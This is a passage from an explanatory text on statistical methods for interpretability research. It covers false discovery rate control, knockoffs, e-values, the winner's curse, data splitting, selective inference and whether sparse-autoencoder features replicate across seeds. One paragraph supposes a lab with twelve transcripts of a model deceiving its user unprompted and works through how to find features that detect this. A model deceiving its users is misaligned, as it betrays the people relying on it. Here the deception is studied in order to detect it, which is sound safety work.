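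Splitting the family also changes what the guarantee covers. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, applied Benjamini–Hochberg separately to each of their language tasks. This controls the FDR of each task's list, but if some task has no real features, every feature on its list is a false discovery. They also point out that controlling selection errors does not show what intervening on the selected features would do. Researchers can also apply the procedure to interventions, as *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) does for ablations of features that respond to a single vocabulary item.

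The mathematical guarantee holds if the p-values are independent or satisfy a condition called positive regression dependence (PRDS), which roughly means that a higher p-value for a noise feature never makes lower p-values more likely for the other features. One-sided tests of normally distributed scores satisfy PRDS if no two scores are negatively correlated. Autoencoder features can violate it because their scores can be negatively correlated. If a "math" feature stays off whenever an "algebra" feature is on, a labelling that happens to favour one will tend to count against the other.

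The Benjamini–Yekutieli variant works under any dependence. It divides every limit by

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m,

which is 2.9 for ten features and 10.3 for 16,384. In the table it selects only two features. The same sum bounds how badly the original procedure can fail: with 16,384 features and a target of 5%, its true FDR could reach 51% under the worst possible dependence. That worst case is contrived, and a real autoencoder is unlikely to come close to it, but a researcher who relies on the original procedure should say that the guarantee is approximate.

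### Allowing a fixed number of false discoveries

Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, instead uses autoencoder features to find out what people's texts are about. In his main example, some participants in an experiment receive a piece of information, and everyone then writes a free-text reaction. A concept counts as present in a reaction if its feature is active on any token. For each of about 10,000 concepts, the researcher tests whether the information changed how often people mention it.

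Carlson supposes that the information truly affects 100 of the concepts. If the tests detect all 100, testing each concept at the 5% level would also select 5% of the other 9,900, or 495. Of the 595 discoveries, 83% would be false. Detecting every real effect is a generous assumption. If the tests detected only half of them, there would be 545 discoveries, and 91% would be false.

He rejects Benjamini–Hochberg because features depend on one another in complicated ways. He also rejects Bonferroni and Benjamini–Yekutieli because they guard against the worst possible dependence and so miss too many real effects. Instead he controls the k-familywise error rate, the probability of making k or more false discoveries. With k = 1 this is the ordinary familywise error rate, and a larger k makes the test more lenient.

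The procedure sets the cutoff by resampling. It subtracts each concept's average, then multiplies each participant's data by a random number from a normal distribution, using the same number for all 10,000 concepts to preserve the correlations between them. It then adds up the results for each concept and records the k-th largest total. It repeats this many times and sets the cutoff at the value that only 5% of the recorded totals exceed. If at least k concepts pass, the procedure can lower the cutoff for the rest and test again. With k = 1, this closely resembles the maximum-statistic method but uses random multipliers instead of shuffled labels.

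Carlson proves that the method works in large samples even when concepts greatly outnumber participants, but only for small k; his condition for the approximation involves the eighth power of k. He suggests fixing a few values in advance, such as 1, 5 and 10, and reporting the smallest k at which each discovery appears. To check whether k is too large, a researcher can assign fake treatment labels at random and see whether the procedure still finds many "effects".

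This rate limits the number of false discoveries, not their share. With k = 10, a procedure may regularly return nine false discoveries, which is acceptable in a list of 900 but makes a list of nine useless.

To compare the methods on the running example, suppose that 100 of the 16,384 features have a true AUC of 0.68 and the rest are independent noise. The FDR methods use q = 0.05, and the other corrections allow a 5% chance of at least one error.

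| Method | AUC needed | Real features found | False discoveries expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.57 | 100 | 814 |
| k-familywise, k = 10 | 0.64 | 86 | 5 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 0.64 | 85 | 4 or 5 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | 0.67 | 62 | 0.3 |
| Bonferroni | 0.685 | 45 | 0.05 |

Benjamini–Hochberg finds nearly twice as many real features as Bonferroni, but also four or five false ones. If the features were much stronger, the choice would hardly matter, because all the methods would find them.

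### Knockoffs and the Pythia-70M study

Near-copies of a feature tend to pass these tests together, since each test looks at one feature at a time. Model-X knockoffs ask whether a feature helps to predict the label when the other features are already known. The method makes a fake copy of each feature and checks whether the real one is more useful:

1. For each feature, generate a fake column of activations called a knockoff. Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged. The knockoffs are made without looking at the labels.
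2. Train one model to predict the labels from the real and fake columns together.
3. For each feature, calculate W, the importance of the real column minus the importance of the fake one.
4. Choose the smallest cutoff t for which (1 + the number of features with W ≤ −t) / (the number with W ≥ t) is at most q.
5. Select every feature with W ≥ t.

For a noise feature, the real column is no more predictive than the fake one, so W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with strongly negative W therefore estimates how many noise features have strongly positive W. The formula in step 4, called knockoff+, adds 1 to this number, which makes the FDR guarantee exact. Because the numerator is then at least 1, the procedure selects either at least 1/q features or none.

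In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied knockoff+ to a small language model, Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. The autoencoder had 32,768 features, but he kept only the 512 with the highest average activation because the method has to estimate how all the features vary together. He then trained a logistic regression to predict whether each sentence was positive, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful coefficients to zero. W was the size of a feature's real coefficient minus the size of its fake one. At q = 0.1, the procedure selected 129 features, all with W of at least 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 features had W at or below −0.158.

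Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 features encode information relevant to sentiment and that 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The 25% figure comes from a selection procedure, which does not establish that the remaining features are noise or spurious correlations.

The null hypothesis is the main problem. Enkhbayar describes a null feature as one with no true association with the label, but in the Model-X framework it is one that gives no further information about the label once the other features are known. Suppose two features in the running example are both on exactly when a prompt contains "doctor". Each has an AUC of 0.79, but neither adds information about the label once the other is known, so both are null in the Model-X sense. A feature that has no association with the label on its own can also be non-null, if it helps the model correct for something such as sentence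 length.

The null also depends on which features the researcher kept. A feature that is only a proxy for one of the 32,256 discarded features could be non-null among the 512 kept features but null among all 32,768. The researcher chose these 512 without using the labels, so the selection does not bias the test, but the 25% applies only to the most active 1.6% of the features.

A feature that was not selected may still carry a signal that the test was too weak to detect. In the study, W was positive for 332 features and zero or negative for 180. If noise features are equally likely to fall on either side of zero, at most about 180 of the positive ones should be noise. That leaves at least about 150 features with some signal, and probably more, since features with weak signals can also get a negative W by chance.

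Some noise features will have negative W whenever the method is working properly, and step 4 uses these negative values to estimate the number of false discoveries. Enkhbayar, however, treats the features with the most negative W as actively misleading.

The FDR guarantee depends on how well the knockoffs imitate the real features. Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian distribution with the same averages and correlations as the real features. Autoencoder activations are never negative and are often exactly zero, whereas Gaussian values can be negative and are almost never exactly zero. One of his top features was active on only 5% of the sentences, so its knockoff can't have looked much like it. Swapping the two would visibly change the data, and a noise feature's W would then no longer be guaranteed to have equal chances of being positive or negative. Enkhbayar acknowledges the Gaussian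 approximation in the abstract, but in the introduction he promises control "regardless of the underlying distribution or model architecture". A simple check would be to shuffle the sentiment labels and rerun the procedure many times. If the guarantee holds, the procedure should select any features in no more than 10% of the runs.

The FDR is an average over repetitions of the study, so the share of false positives in any one list can be higher. Even with perfect knockoffs, a researcher therefore could not report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives", as Enkhbayar suggests. He also describes his study as the first use of knockoffs in interpretability, but an earlier paper, listed in the bibliography of *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), had used them for concept-based explanations of image classifiers.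 His study may still be the first to apply them to autoencoder features.

### E-values and e-BH

A p-value normally requires the researcher to decide in advance how many prompts to test. Interpretability researchers often check results as they come in and stop when the evidence seems strong enough, which raises the false positive rate. E-values control that rate even when researchers stop this way.

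An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. One way to get one is to bet against the null hypothesis at fair odds and record the capital. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, uses such bets to evaluate experiments that intervene on a model. The capital starts at 1, and after n tests it is

(1 + λ₁(B₁ − μ)) × (1 + λ₂(B₂ − μ)) × … × (1 + λₙ(Bₙ − μ)),

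where B is the outcome of each test on a scale from 0 to 1, μ is its average under the null hypothesis, and λ is the size of the bet, which may depend on earlier outcomes but not on the current one. If the null hypothesis is true, the capital does not grow on average. A result called Ville's inequality then says that the probability of its ever reaching 1/α is at most α. A researcher can watch the capital after every prompt, stop when it reaches 20, and reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

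Suppose the null hypothesis is that removing a feature is no more likely to lower the model's score on a prompt than to raise it. Let B be 1 if the score falls and 0 if it rises, and let μ = 0.5 and λ = 1. Each fall multiplies the capital by 1.5, and each rise halves it. If removing the feature lowers the score on 80% of prompts, the capital typically reaches 20 after about 16 prompts.

To test m features at a target FDR of q, the e-BH procedure sorts their e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least m/(qk), and selects the top k features. It controls the FDR under any dependence between the e-values. Each selected noise feature has an e-value e of at least m/(qk), so its contribution to the false share of the selection, 1/k, is at most q × e/m. The false share is therefore at most q/m times the sum of the noise features' e-values. There are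 at most m of these e-values, each with an expected value of at most 1, so the expected false share is at most q. Correlations don't affect this bound, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values however the terms are related.

*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera's poster at an ICML 2026 workshop, tested whether features are necessary for GPT-2 small to complete the same kind of two-name sentence that Moghadasi and Ghaderi studied. The test compared the model's behaviour with and without each feature. At a target FDR of 5%, e-BH selected six of the 89 candidates, and five of the six had published interpretations that fit the task. On an artificial task with known answers, the procedure made no false discoveries in ten runs.

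Selecting six features out of 89 requires each to have an e-value of at least 89/(0.05 × 6), or about 297. With the bets described above, a feature whose removal lowers the score on 80% of prompts would need about 31 prompts to reach that value, compared with 16 if it were the only feature tested. The guarantee also assumes that nobody picked the 89 candidates by looking at the same ablation results.

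Khera reports that Model-X knockoffs with a Gaussian fit selected none of the features on the same data. This may be weak evidence about which method is more sensitive. If the comparison used knockoff+ at the same 5% level, the procedure had to select either no features or at least 20, so it could not have returned just these six. Khera does not specify in the abstract which version of knockoffs he used. An older version, which does not add 1 to the estimated number of false discoveries, has no such minimum but controls only a slightly weaker form of the FDR.

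The methods also test different hypotheses. Khera's e-values measure the effect of removing a feature, while knockoffs test whether a feature helps predict an outcome from the activations. A feature could easily pass one test and fail the other, even with unlimited data. A fairer comparison would apply both procedures to the same null hypothesis and choose a q at which knockoff+ can return a short list.

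### Significant neurons in TabPFN

Knauer and Rodner's *In Search of Grandmother Cells* tested 2,304 neurons in TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data, to find neurons that respond to medical diagnoses. The test used records of emergency department visits. The study shows how a correction can make it impossible for one of two measures to reach significance.

They called a neuron salient for a diagnosis if it carried more information about it than other neurons did. The p-value for saliency was the share of neurons that carried at least as much information about the diagnosis. The top neuron out of N therefore always has p = 1/N, even if every neuron is noise. To correct for N neurons, C diagnoses and two measures, they multiplied by 2NC. The smallest possible corrected value is

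2NC × 1/N = 2C,

which is above 1 even for a single diagnosis. No amount of data could make saliency significant. One neuron carried more information about transport accidents than any other neuron in the network, and its corrected p-value was 1.00.

The other measure, selectivity, was a diagnosis's share of the neuron's total surprisal over all diagnoses, where surprisal is the negative logarithm of the saliency p-value. The p-value for a selectivity of s was (1 − s)^(C−1), which can be extremely small. The two significant results, out of four prediction tasks, must both have come from selectivity. One neuron had a selectivity of 0.73 for congenital conditions, with a corrected p-value of 0.000002, and another had 0.62 for transport accidents, with a corrected p-value of 0.006. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that selectivity effectively determines significance, although their abstract describes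 the neurons as significant on both measures.

The formula for selectivity assumes that a neuron's surprisals for different diagnoses are independent. Suppose there are 24 diagnoses, and a neuron's surprisal is always the same for 23 of them because common illnesses tend to affect the same inputs. A neuron that carries little information about those 23 then needs only a moderate surprisal for the remaining one to look highly selective. The chance of a selectivity of at least 0.73 for that diagnosis is about 1.6%, so about 36 of the 2,304 neurons would reach it by chance, whereas the formula gives a probability of less than one in a trillion. Real diagnoses are less closely related, but the example shows that the reported p-values depend strongly on independence, which medical data are unlikely to satisfy.

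Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, fixed both problems in a later version of the method, in which a neuron's saliency can be statistically significant. Saliency is now the normalized mutual information itself, which measures how much a neuron's activation reveals about a diagnosis, and no longer depends on the neuron's rank. They compute p-values for both measures by shuffling diagnoses across patient visits, keeping each visit's full set together, and apply a maximum-statistic correction.

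Fewer than 1% of the neurons passed. The most salient and selective ones responded to diagnoses such as cancer, heart failure and depression, but not to congenital conditions or transport accidents. This gives some reason to doubt the original two findings, but it is not a direct failure to replicate them, because Knauer and colleagues also used a newer TabPFN with twice as many layers and changed how they measured saliency.

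The new method still combines the two p-values with a Bonferroni correction. If this means doubling the smaller one, as in the original study, a neuron passes when either measure is strong enough. To show that a neuron is both salient and selective, a researcher should require both corrected p-values to be below 0.05.

### Whether to correct at all

Some researchers object to these corrections altogether. They argue that early research is meant to generate ideas, and that a missed discovery may do more harm than a false one that somebody later discards. Carlson takes this concern seriously, so he accepts several false discoveries instead of insisting on none.

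The running example suggests that exploration should use a lenient correction rather than none. Without correction, the researcher gets a list of 914 features that includes all 100 real ones. With Benjamini–Hochberg, the list has about 90 features, and 85 of them are real. Skipping the correction therefore adds 15 real features and about 810 false ones. That might be worthwhile if the next test is quick and automatic, but not if a person has to read examples for each feature. In either case, the researcher should describe the listed features as candidates and report how many features the search covered.

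A p-value describes how often a procedure would mislead, so it depends on how the researcher chose the feature to report. Testing only feature 4,217 is a different procedure from testing all 16,384 features and reporting the best. This answers another objection, that the family is arbitrary because the evidence about feature 4,217 seems to be the same in both cases. Two researchers with identical data can correctly report different p-values if one of them named the feature in advance, but neither can validly choose the smaller family after seeing the results.

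A deeper objection is that no feature in a trained network is likely to have exactly zero association with a concept, so the null hypothesis is always false and the size of the association is what matters. On this view, researchers should estimate all the associations together in a hierarchical model, which pulls extreme estimates towards the average. If the true AUCs follow a normal distribution with mean M and variance τ², and each measured AUC has error variance σ², the estimate for a feature is

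M + (measured AUC − M) × τ²/(τ² + σ²).

In the running example, σ is 0.041. If the measured scores vary no more than this error would produce, the estimate of τ is zero and every feature's score moves to the average. The best noise feature, with a measured AUC of 0.66, moves to 0.50. The method requires no significance test, and it also corrects the effect size.

The idea is sound, but the model has to suit the data. Suppose 100 features have a true AUC of 0.75 and the other 16,284 are noise. The true AUCs then have a variance of only about 0.0004, and the formula shrinks a measured 0.75 to about 0.55, badly understating the AUC of a real feature. A model in which most features have no association and a few have a large one would keep the estimate near 0.75. The researcher therefore has to make a reasonable guess about how common and how strong real features are, which Bonferroni does not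 require.

Shrinkage is also a correction for multiple comparisons, not a reason to ignore them. It uses the scores of all 16,384 features to estimate how far the best score can be trusted. A researcher who reports only the best feature and its raw AUC has not corrected for multiple comparisons, by shrinkage or otherwise.

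## Testing a unit after the data have picked it

Suppose feature 4,217 has the highest AUC of the 16,384 features in the running example. The researcher will want a p-value for this feature and a confidence interval for its true AUC, meaning the AUC it would have on an unlimited supply of similar prompts. Picking the feature for its high AUC makes the standard p-value too small and the standard interval too high.

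### The winner's curse

A measured AUC is the true AUC plus sampling error. A search that picks the feature with the highest measured AUC is more likely to pick one whose error is positive, so the selected feature's measured AUC is usually too high. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

Treat the luck as normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.04, and suppose the researcher reports only features that pass the Bonferroni cutoff of 0.685. A feature with a true AUC of A that passes will have an average score of

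A + 0.04 × φ(a)/(1 − Φ(a)), where a = (0.685 − A)/0.04.

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area to the left of a point.

| True AUC | Chance of passing | Average score when it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2% | 0.70 |
| 0.65 | 19% | 0.71 |
| 0.70 | 65% | 0.72 |
| 0.75 | 95% | 0.75 |

The reported scores are nearly the same for all four features, although the true scores differ a lot. A stricter cutoff inflates the reported scores even more, as it probably did in small brain-imaging studies.

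Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for selection. In their review *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated searches for the best of several candidates and built a standard 90% interval around each winner. When no candidate had a real effect, the interval contained the winner's true value less than 1% of the time. This rose to 78% with a moderate effect and 89% with a strong one, because a candidate with a strong effect can be selected without a lucky estimate.

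The error also arises when the data select every effect that passes a threshold, rather than only the largest. Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2017), in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, imagine many research groups that each measure one effect and test it only if the estimate is more than one standard deviation from zero. A nominal 5% test then rejects 16% of the true null hypotheses that the groups test. To bring this back to 5%, they would have to raise their cutoff from 1.96 to 2.41 standard deviations.

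Picking features by their scores is standard practice. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering concepts from language models, scores each autoencoder feature by its highest Matthews correlation (a measure of agreement between two yes-or-no variables) across nine thresholds. This is a sensible way to choose a feature, but the chosen feature's highest correlation would overstate how well it does on new inputs.

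### Testing on fresh prompts

The simplest remedy is data splitting. The researcher picks features on the 200 discovery prompts and tests them on 100 fresh confirmation prompts, 50 with the concept and 50 without. Luck on the discovery prompts doesn't carry over to the fresh ones, so the standard formulas work again. With 50 prompts of each kind, a noise feature's AUC has a standard deviation of 0.058. A single feature named before the confirmation test needs an AUC of about 0.595 to be significant at the 5% level. If the researcher tests twenty features with a Bonferroni correction, each needs about 0.663.

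A great advantage of splitting the data is that the confirmation test is valid even if the researcher can't reconstruct every choice that led to the feature.

Jeong, Fox and Johari (2024), in *Identifying Sparse Treatment Effects in High-dimensional Outcome Spaces*, recommend the same two-step design for medical trials, where a small pilot study often comes before a larger trial anyway. They simulated a treatment that lowered the glucose of diabetes patients only between noon and 2 p.m. The usual summary, the percentage of the whole day spent in a healthy range, did not show the effect, while a two-hour window seemed to capture it. A scientist can search the pilot data for the right window, then test only the chosen windows in the trial, with a much smaller correction. In the running example, the researcher could use the discovery prompts to choose between a feature's maximum and its mean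 over tokens.

Splitting the data reduces statistical power. Suppose one feature has a true AUC of 0.68 and the other 16,383 are noise. That feature will be found only if it ranks high enough in the discovery data and then passes the confirmation test.

| Features carried forward | AUC needed on fresh prompts | Chance of finding the real feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.595 | 63% |
| 5 | 0.635 | 68% |
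| 20 | 0.663 | 58% |
| 100 | 0.691 | 41% |

Carrying forward a few features works best here. Carrying forward only one often selects a noise feature that scored well by chance, while carrying forward 100 makes the multiple-comparisons correction too strict.

The division of the data matters more. If the researcher has 300 prompts and carries five features forward, using 200 for discovery gives the 68% chance in the table. Using 150 gives about 62%, and using 100 gives only 35%, because the real feature often fails to make the top five. Using 240 leaves too few prompts for confirmation, and the chance falls to 49%. For a feature with a true AUC of 0.9, almost any reasonable division would work.

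A weaker winner's curse returns if the researcher tests twenty features and reports only the best confirmation score. When all twenty features are noise, the best score averages 0.61. Reporting all twenty scores avoids this.

### How the two sets of prompts can leak

Splitting works only if the confirmation prompts are independent of the discovery prompts. In the ten-template example, one feature is on only for the words "Quick question:". If the confirmation prompts come from the same templates, this feature will be on for 10 of the 50 medical prompts and no other prompts. Its AUC will be 0.60, so it will pass the test even though it responds to a template's wording rather than to medical content. The researcher should write new templates for confirmation or, if that is impossible, keep each template entirely on one side of the split.

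Near-duplicates between the discovery and confirmation sets cause a similar problem. Suppose 30 of the 100 confirmation prompts are close copies of discovery prompts, and the best noise feature scored 0.66 in discovery. Its expected score in confirmation is then about 0.55 instead of 0.50, and it passes the 0.595 cutoff about 20% of the time. Prompts written by a language model are especially likely to include near-duplicates, since models tend to reuse phrasing.

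Researchers can also weaken a confirmation set by reusing it. Someone who tests a feature, sees it fail, picks another from the discovery data and tests it on the same prompts has two chances of a false positive. After five such attempts at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 23%. Rewording the concept after reading the failures also counts as another attempt. The researcher can divide the 5% among a planned number of attempts, or hold back some prompts until the final test.

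### Conditioning on the win

Splitting leaves the discovery prompts out of the test of the selected unit, although they still contain some usable evidence. Conditional inference is meant to recover that evidence. Fithian and colleagues start from the principle that "the answer must be valid, given that the question was asked." They propose controlling the selective error rate, the chance of a false rejection among the occasions when the researcher would have chosen to run that test.

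The simplest case has two features with independent, normally distributed scores. Feature 1 scores y and wins, and feature 2 scores l. Given that feature 1 won and that the runner-up scored l, the winning score must lie above l, so it follows a normal curve with everything below l removed. If the winner's true AUC is 0.5, the chance of a score of at least y is

p = [1 − Φ((y − 0.5)/0.041)] / [1 − Φ((l − 0.5)/0.041)].

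This is the winner's ordinary p-value divided by the runner-up's. With more than two features, l is the highest score among the rest. The table shows the same winning score with two different runners-up.

| Winner | Runner-up | Ordinary p | Conditional p | Ordinary 95% interval | Conditional 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.54 to 0.70 | 0.53 to 0.70 |
| 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.002 | 0.47 | 0.54 to 0.70 | 0.00 to 0.68 |

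The conditional test loses almost no evidence when the top-scoring unit has a clear lead, but it loses nearly all of it after a near-tie. In the near-tie here, the test discards the fact that the top unit scored above 0.61 and uses only its lead of 0.01. Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that confidence intervals of this kind can be infinitely wide on average.

A close runner-up can make the winner's conditional p-value large even when both features are real. This is a serious drawback for autoencoders, which often contain several features for similar things. If two real features score 0.750 and 0.748, each is about six standard deviations above chance, yet the winner's conditional p-value is 0.74. The formula also assumes that the scores are independent, which they would not be for two such similar features.

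There are still good arguments for conditioning. Neufeld and colleagues simulated one candidate with a real effect among others with none, and gave the winner a 90% interval with a Bonferroni correction. These intervals contained the true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the wrong candidate won, so a researcher who picked the wrong candidate would be overconfident. Fithian and colleagues add that selective error control works across a discipline without coordination. If every laboratory controls its own selective error rate at 5%, in the long run at most 5% of the true null hypotheses that laboratories choose to test will produce false positives. Controlling the familywise error rate within each laboratory does not guarantee this.

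### Carving, thinning and fission

Several methods lie between splitting and full conditioning. They differ in which information picks the feature and which information remains for the test.

| Method | Used to pick | Used to test | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Some of the prompts | The other prompts | Independent prompts |
| Full conditioning | All prompts | All prompts, given the pick | An exact selection rule and a known distribution |
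| Carving | Some of the prompts | All prompts, given the pick | An exact selection rule and a known distribution |
| Thinning | A noisy copy of the data | An independent remainder | A known type of distribution |
| Fission | A noisy copy of the data | A remainder that depends on the copy | A known distribution for the remainder, given the copy |

Data carving picks a feature on the discovery prompts, as splitting does, but then tests it on the discovery and confirmation prompts together, adjusting for the selection. Fithian and colleagues illustrate the gain with two independent measurements of the same quantity, which a researcher studies only if the first exceeds 3. Splitting uses only the second measurement, while carving uses the sum of both, conditional on the first exceeding 3. If the true value is far above 3, the first measurement was almost certain to pass, so nearly all of its information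 is still available for the test. The interval from splitting is then about 41% longer than it needs to be. Fithian and colleagues also prove that in a broad class of standard models, some other test is always at least as powerful as splitting and sometimes more powerful. But the calculation requires the exact selection rule, which a researcher can't provide after looking through the top features and choosing one that seemed interesting.

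Thinning divides each score instead of the prompts. For a normal score Y with known variance σ², the researcher chooses a fraction ε, draws random noise ζ with mean zero and variance ε(1 − ε)σ², and computes

Y₁ = εY + ζ and Y₂ = Y − Y₁.

The two parts are independent, so the researcher can pick the winner using Y₁ and estimate its true score as Y₂/(1 − ε). With ε = 2/3 in the running example, this estimate has a standard deviation of 0.071, about the same as an estimate from a third of the prompts. The noise also has to be correlated across features in the same way as the scores. Splitting the prompts meets this requirement automatically, so it is usually the better choice when the prompts are available.

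Thinning is more useful when there is nothing to split, for example when a paper gives only one score per feature. It also helps when a researcher groups prompts by their activations and then tests which features differ between the groups. Fresh prompts don't solve this problem, because the researcher has to assign them to groups using the same activations being tested. Biologists have the same problem when they group cells by gene activity and then test which genes differ between the groups.

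Neufeld and colleagues tried several methods on this biological problem, first with 1,000 blood cells of one type, where there should have been almost nothing to find. Ordinary p-values were much too small. Thinning gave larger p-values, but they were still somewhat too small, probably because the gene counts did not follow the assumed distributions. In a second data set with two real cell types, the ordinary analysis found 800 of 1,000 genes significant at the 1% level, while the selective methods found between 644 and 714.

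Autoencoder activations include many exact zeros, so they are also unlikely to fit a convenient distribution. Fission can handle some data that thinning cannot, including yes-or-no data such as whether a feature is on, but its two parts are dependent, which makes the analysis difficult and rules out standard software.

### The case for testing the whole family

Goeman and Solari (2022), in *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference*, question the practice of selecting hypotheses and then testing them conditional on their selection. They show that for any such procedure, there is one on the full family of hypotheses that rejects at least the same hypotheses and still controls the error rate.

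If a procedure has an error rate of at most 5% for every possible selection, its average error rate over all selections is also at most 5%, so it is already valid for the full family. A researcher who gives up the conditional guarantee can also use the information that conditioning discards, and may be able to reject more null hypotheses.

Goeman and Solari simulated 100 null hypotheses, up to ten of them false, and tested the one with the smallest p-value. The test that conditioned on this selection lost power as they added real effects, because a low second-smallest p-value makes the selected hypothesis harder to reject. An unconditional test of the same hypothesis was more powerful in every scenario, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure made the most rejections.

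In the running example, correcting for all the features also has more power than splitting the data. If the researcher scores all 16,384 features on all 300 prompts, the Bonferroni cutoff is an AUC of about 0.65, and a feature with a true AUC of 0.68 passes 83% of the time. The best split in the earlier table found it 68% of the time.

A conditional method can still beat a full-family one. If 99 of 100 p-values are close to 1, the winner passes the conditional test at p = 0.05, while a full-family correction requires about 0.0005. Goeman and Solari also offer an improvement that keeps the split. If every feature carried forward passes a procedure that controls the familywise error rate, the researcher can test a second batch at the same familywise error rate, provided that they chose the batch using only the discovery data. This makes it worth ranking more features than the first batch needs.

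Splitting the prompts is still the practical choice when nobody can list the family of tests, for example when a person thought of the concept while reading the feature's top examples. Fresh prompts can also check whether the result generalises if they differ from the discovery prompts, for example by coming from new templates or another source. Pooling all 300 prompts gives more power to rule out chance but loses this check. The gain in power also assumes a fixed supply of prompts, so it may matter less to a researcher who can write more.

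### Intervals for several selected features

A researcher who reports the AUCs of several selected features needs intervals that allow for the selection. The false coverage rate is the expected share of reported intervals that miss the true value. Benjamini and Yekutieli's 2005 method controls it at α by giving each of the S selected features, out of a family of m, an interval with confidence level

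1 − S × α/m.

If the researcher selects 20 of the 16,384 features and sets α to 5%, each selected feature needs a 99.994% interval. A feature that scored 0.75 on the 200 discovery prompts gets an interval from about 0.61 to 0.89. The interval is still centred on an inflated score, but it is wide enough to compensate.

Confirmation data do better with half as many prompts. If the feature also scores 0.75 on the 100 fresh prompts, an ordinary 95% interval runs from about 0.65 to 0.85. This interval needs no adjustment if the researcher reports all twenty features, because the fresh prompts played no part in choosing them. If only eight pass and the researcher reports just those, the adjustment has to count all twenty features tested. It raises the confidence level to 1 − 8 × 0.05/20, or 98%, and widens the interval to 0.64 to 0.86.

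Goeman and Solari point out that this error rate creates an odd incentive to select more features. Each interval narrows as the selection grows, and a researcher who reports all 16,384 features can use ordinary 95% intervals. Feature 4,217, with a discovery score of 0.75, would then get an interval of 0.68 to 0.82 simply because the table is longer. Like the FDR, this rate describes the whole table, not the few rows that readers will remember. The researcher should fix the selection rule in advance and use it to decide which intervals to report.

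### Where fresh data are cheap

For many concepts, interpretability researchers can get confirmation data by writing more prompts and running the model again, whereas brain researchers have to recruit and scan more people. With 1,000 fresh prompts, half of them medical, a single named feature is significant at an AUC of 0.53, and each of twenty features at 0.55. A Bonferroni correction for the full family raises the threshold only to 0.58, so the choice between splitting and full-family testing hardly matters. Researchers studying common concepts therefore have little excuse for publishing only a feature's discovery score.

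With a large sample, an AUC of 0.53 can be statistically significant and still be useless. The researcher should decide beforehand how high the AUC has to be for the claim to be interesting.

Rare behaviours are much harder to confirm. Suppose a laboratory has twelve transcripts in which a model deceived its user without being told to, along with many thousands of ordinary ones. Adding ordinary transcripts soon stops helping, because with n₁ examples of the behaviour, the standard deviation of a noise feature's AUC cannot fall below about

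1/√(12 × n₁),

which is 0.083 for twelve. If the researcher uses eight of the deceptive transcripts for discovery and four for confirmation, a single feature needs a confirmation AUC of about 0.74, and each of five features needs about 0.825.

Correcting for the full family has a practical advantage here over splitting the data. Each of the 16,384 features needs an AUC of about 0.85 to pass when tested on all twelve deceptive transcripts. If activations are roughly normal, a feature with a true AUC of 0.90 will pass nearly 90% of the time, compared with about 75% if the data are split and five features are carried forward. Asking the model to role-play deception would supply many more examples, but a feature that detects role-play may not detect real deception.

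### Replication in a retrained autoencoder

Fresh prompts test whether a particular feature responds to the concept, but not whether retraining the autoencoder would produce the same feature. Training starts from random numbers determined by a seed, and different seeds can lead to different features.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the seed. They paired the features one to one to maximize the average similarity of the paired directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared encoders or decoders, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. In an autoencoder with about 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared. In one with about 33,000 features, trained on the much smaller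 Pythia 160M, 42% were shared. When they trained nine autoencoders on the smaller model, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight.

A feature can have a convincing description even if it isn't shared between autoencoders. Shared features had better explanation scores on average, but many unshared ones also scored well. One unshared feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.865, but its cosine similarity with its partner in the other autoencoder was only 0.10.

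The 30% figure does not apply to autoencoders in general. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap in smaller autoencoders and after longer training. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a small penalty on large weights, which raised the share of active features common to different seeds from under 2% to about 35% on Pythia-70M. The penalty also left only 1,699 of 16,384 features active in the version they examined most closely, and they suspect much of the benefit came from having fewer features.

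*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should routinely measure consistency and that high consistency is achievable. It reports a consistency of 0.80 for autoencoders trained on a language model. This is the average similarity of paired features, not the share that match, so it does not directly contradict the 30% figure. For example, the average would be 0.80 if 70% of pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest had 0.45.

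The two groups disagree about which design is more consistent. Song and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial data with 16 known directions. TopK autoencoders, which allow a fixed number of active features per token, recovered the directions far better than standard ones, scoring 0.97 compared with 0.63. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between seeds for TopK than for standard autoencoders on GPT-2. The artificial test gave each autoencoder exactly as many features as there were directions, which nobody can do for a real model.

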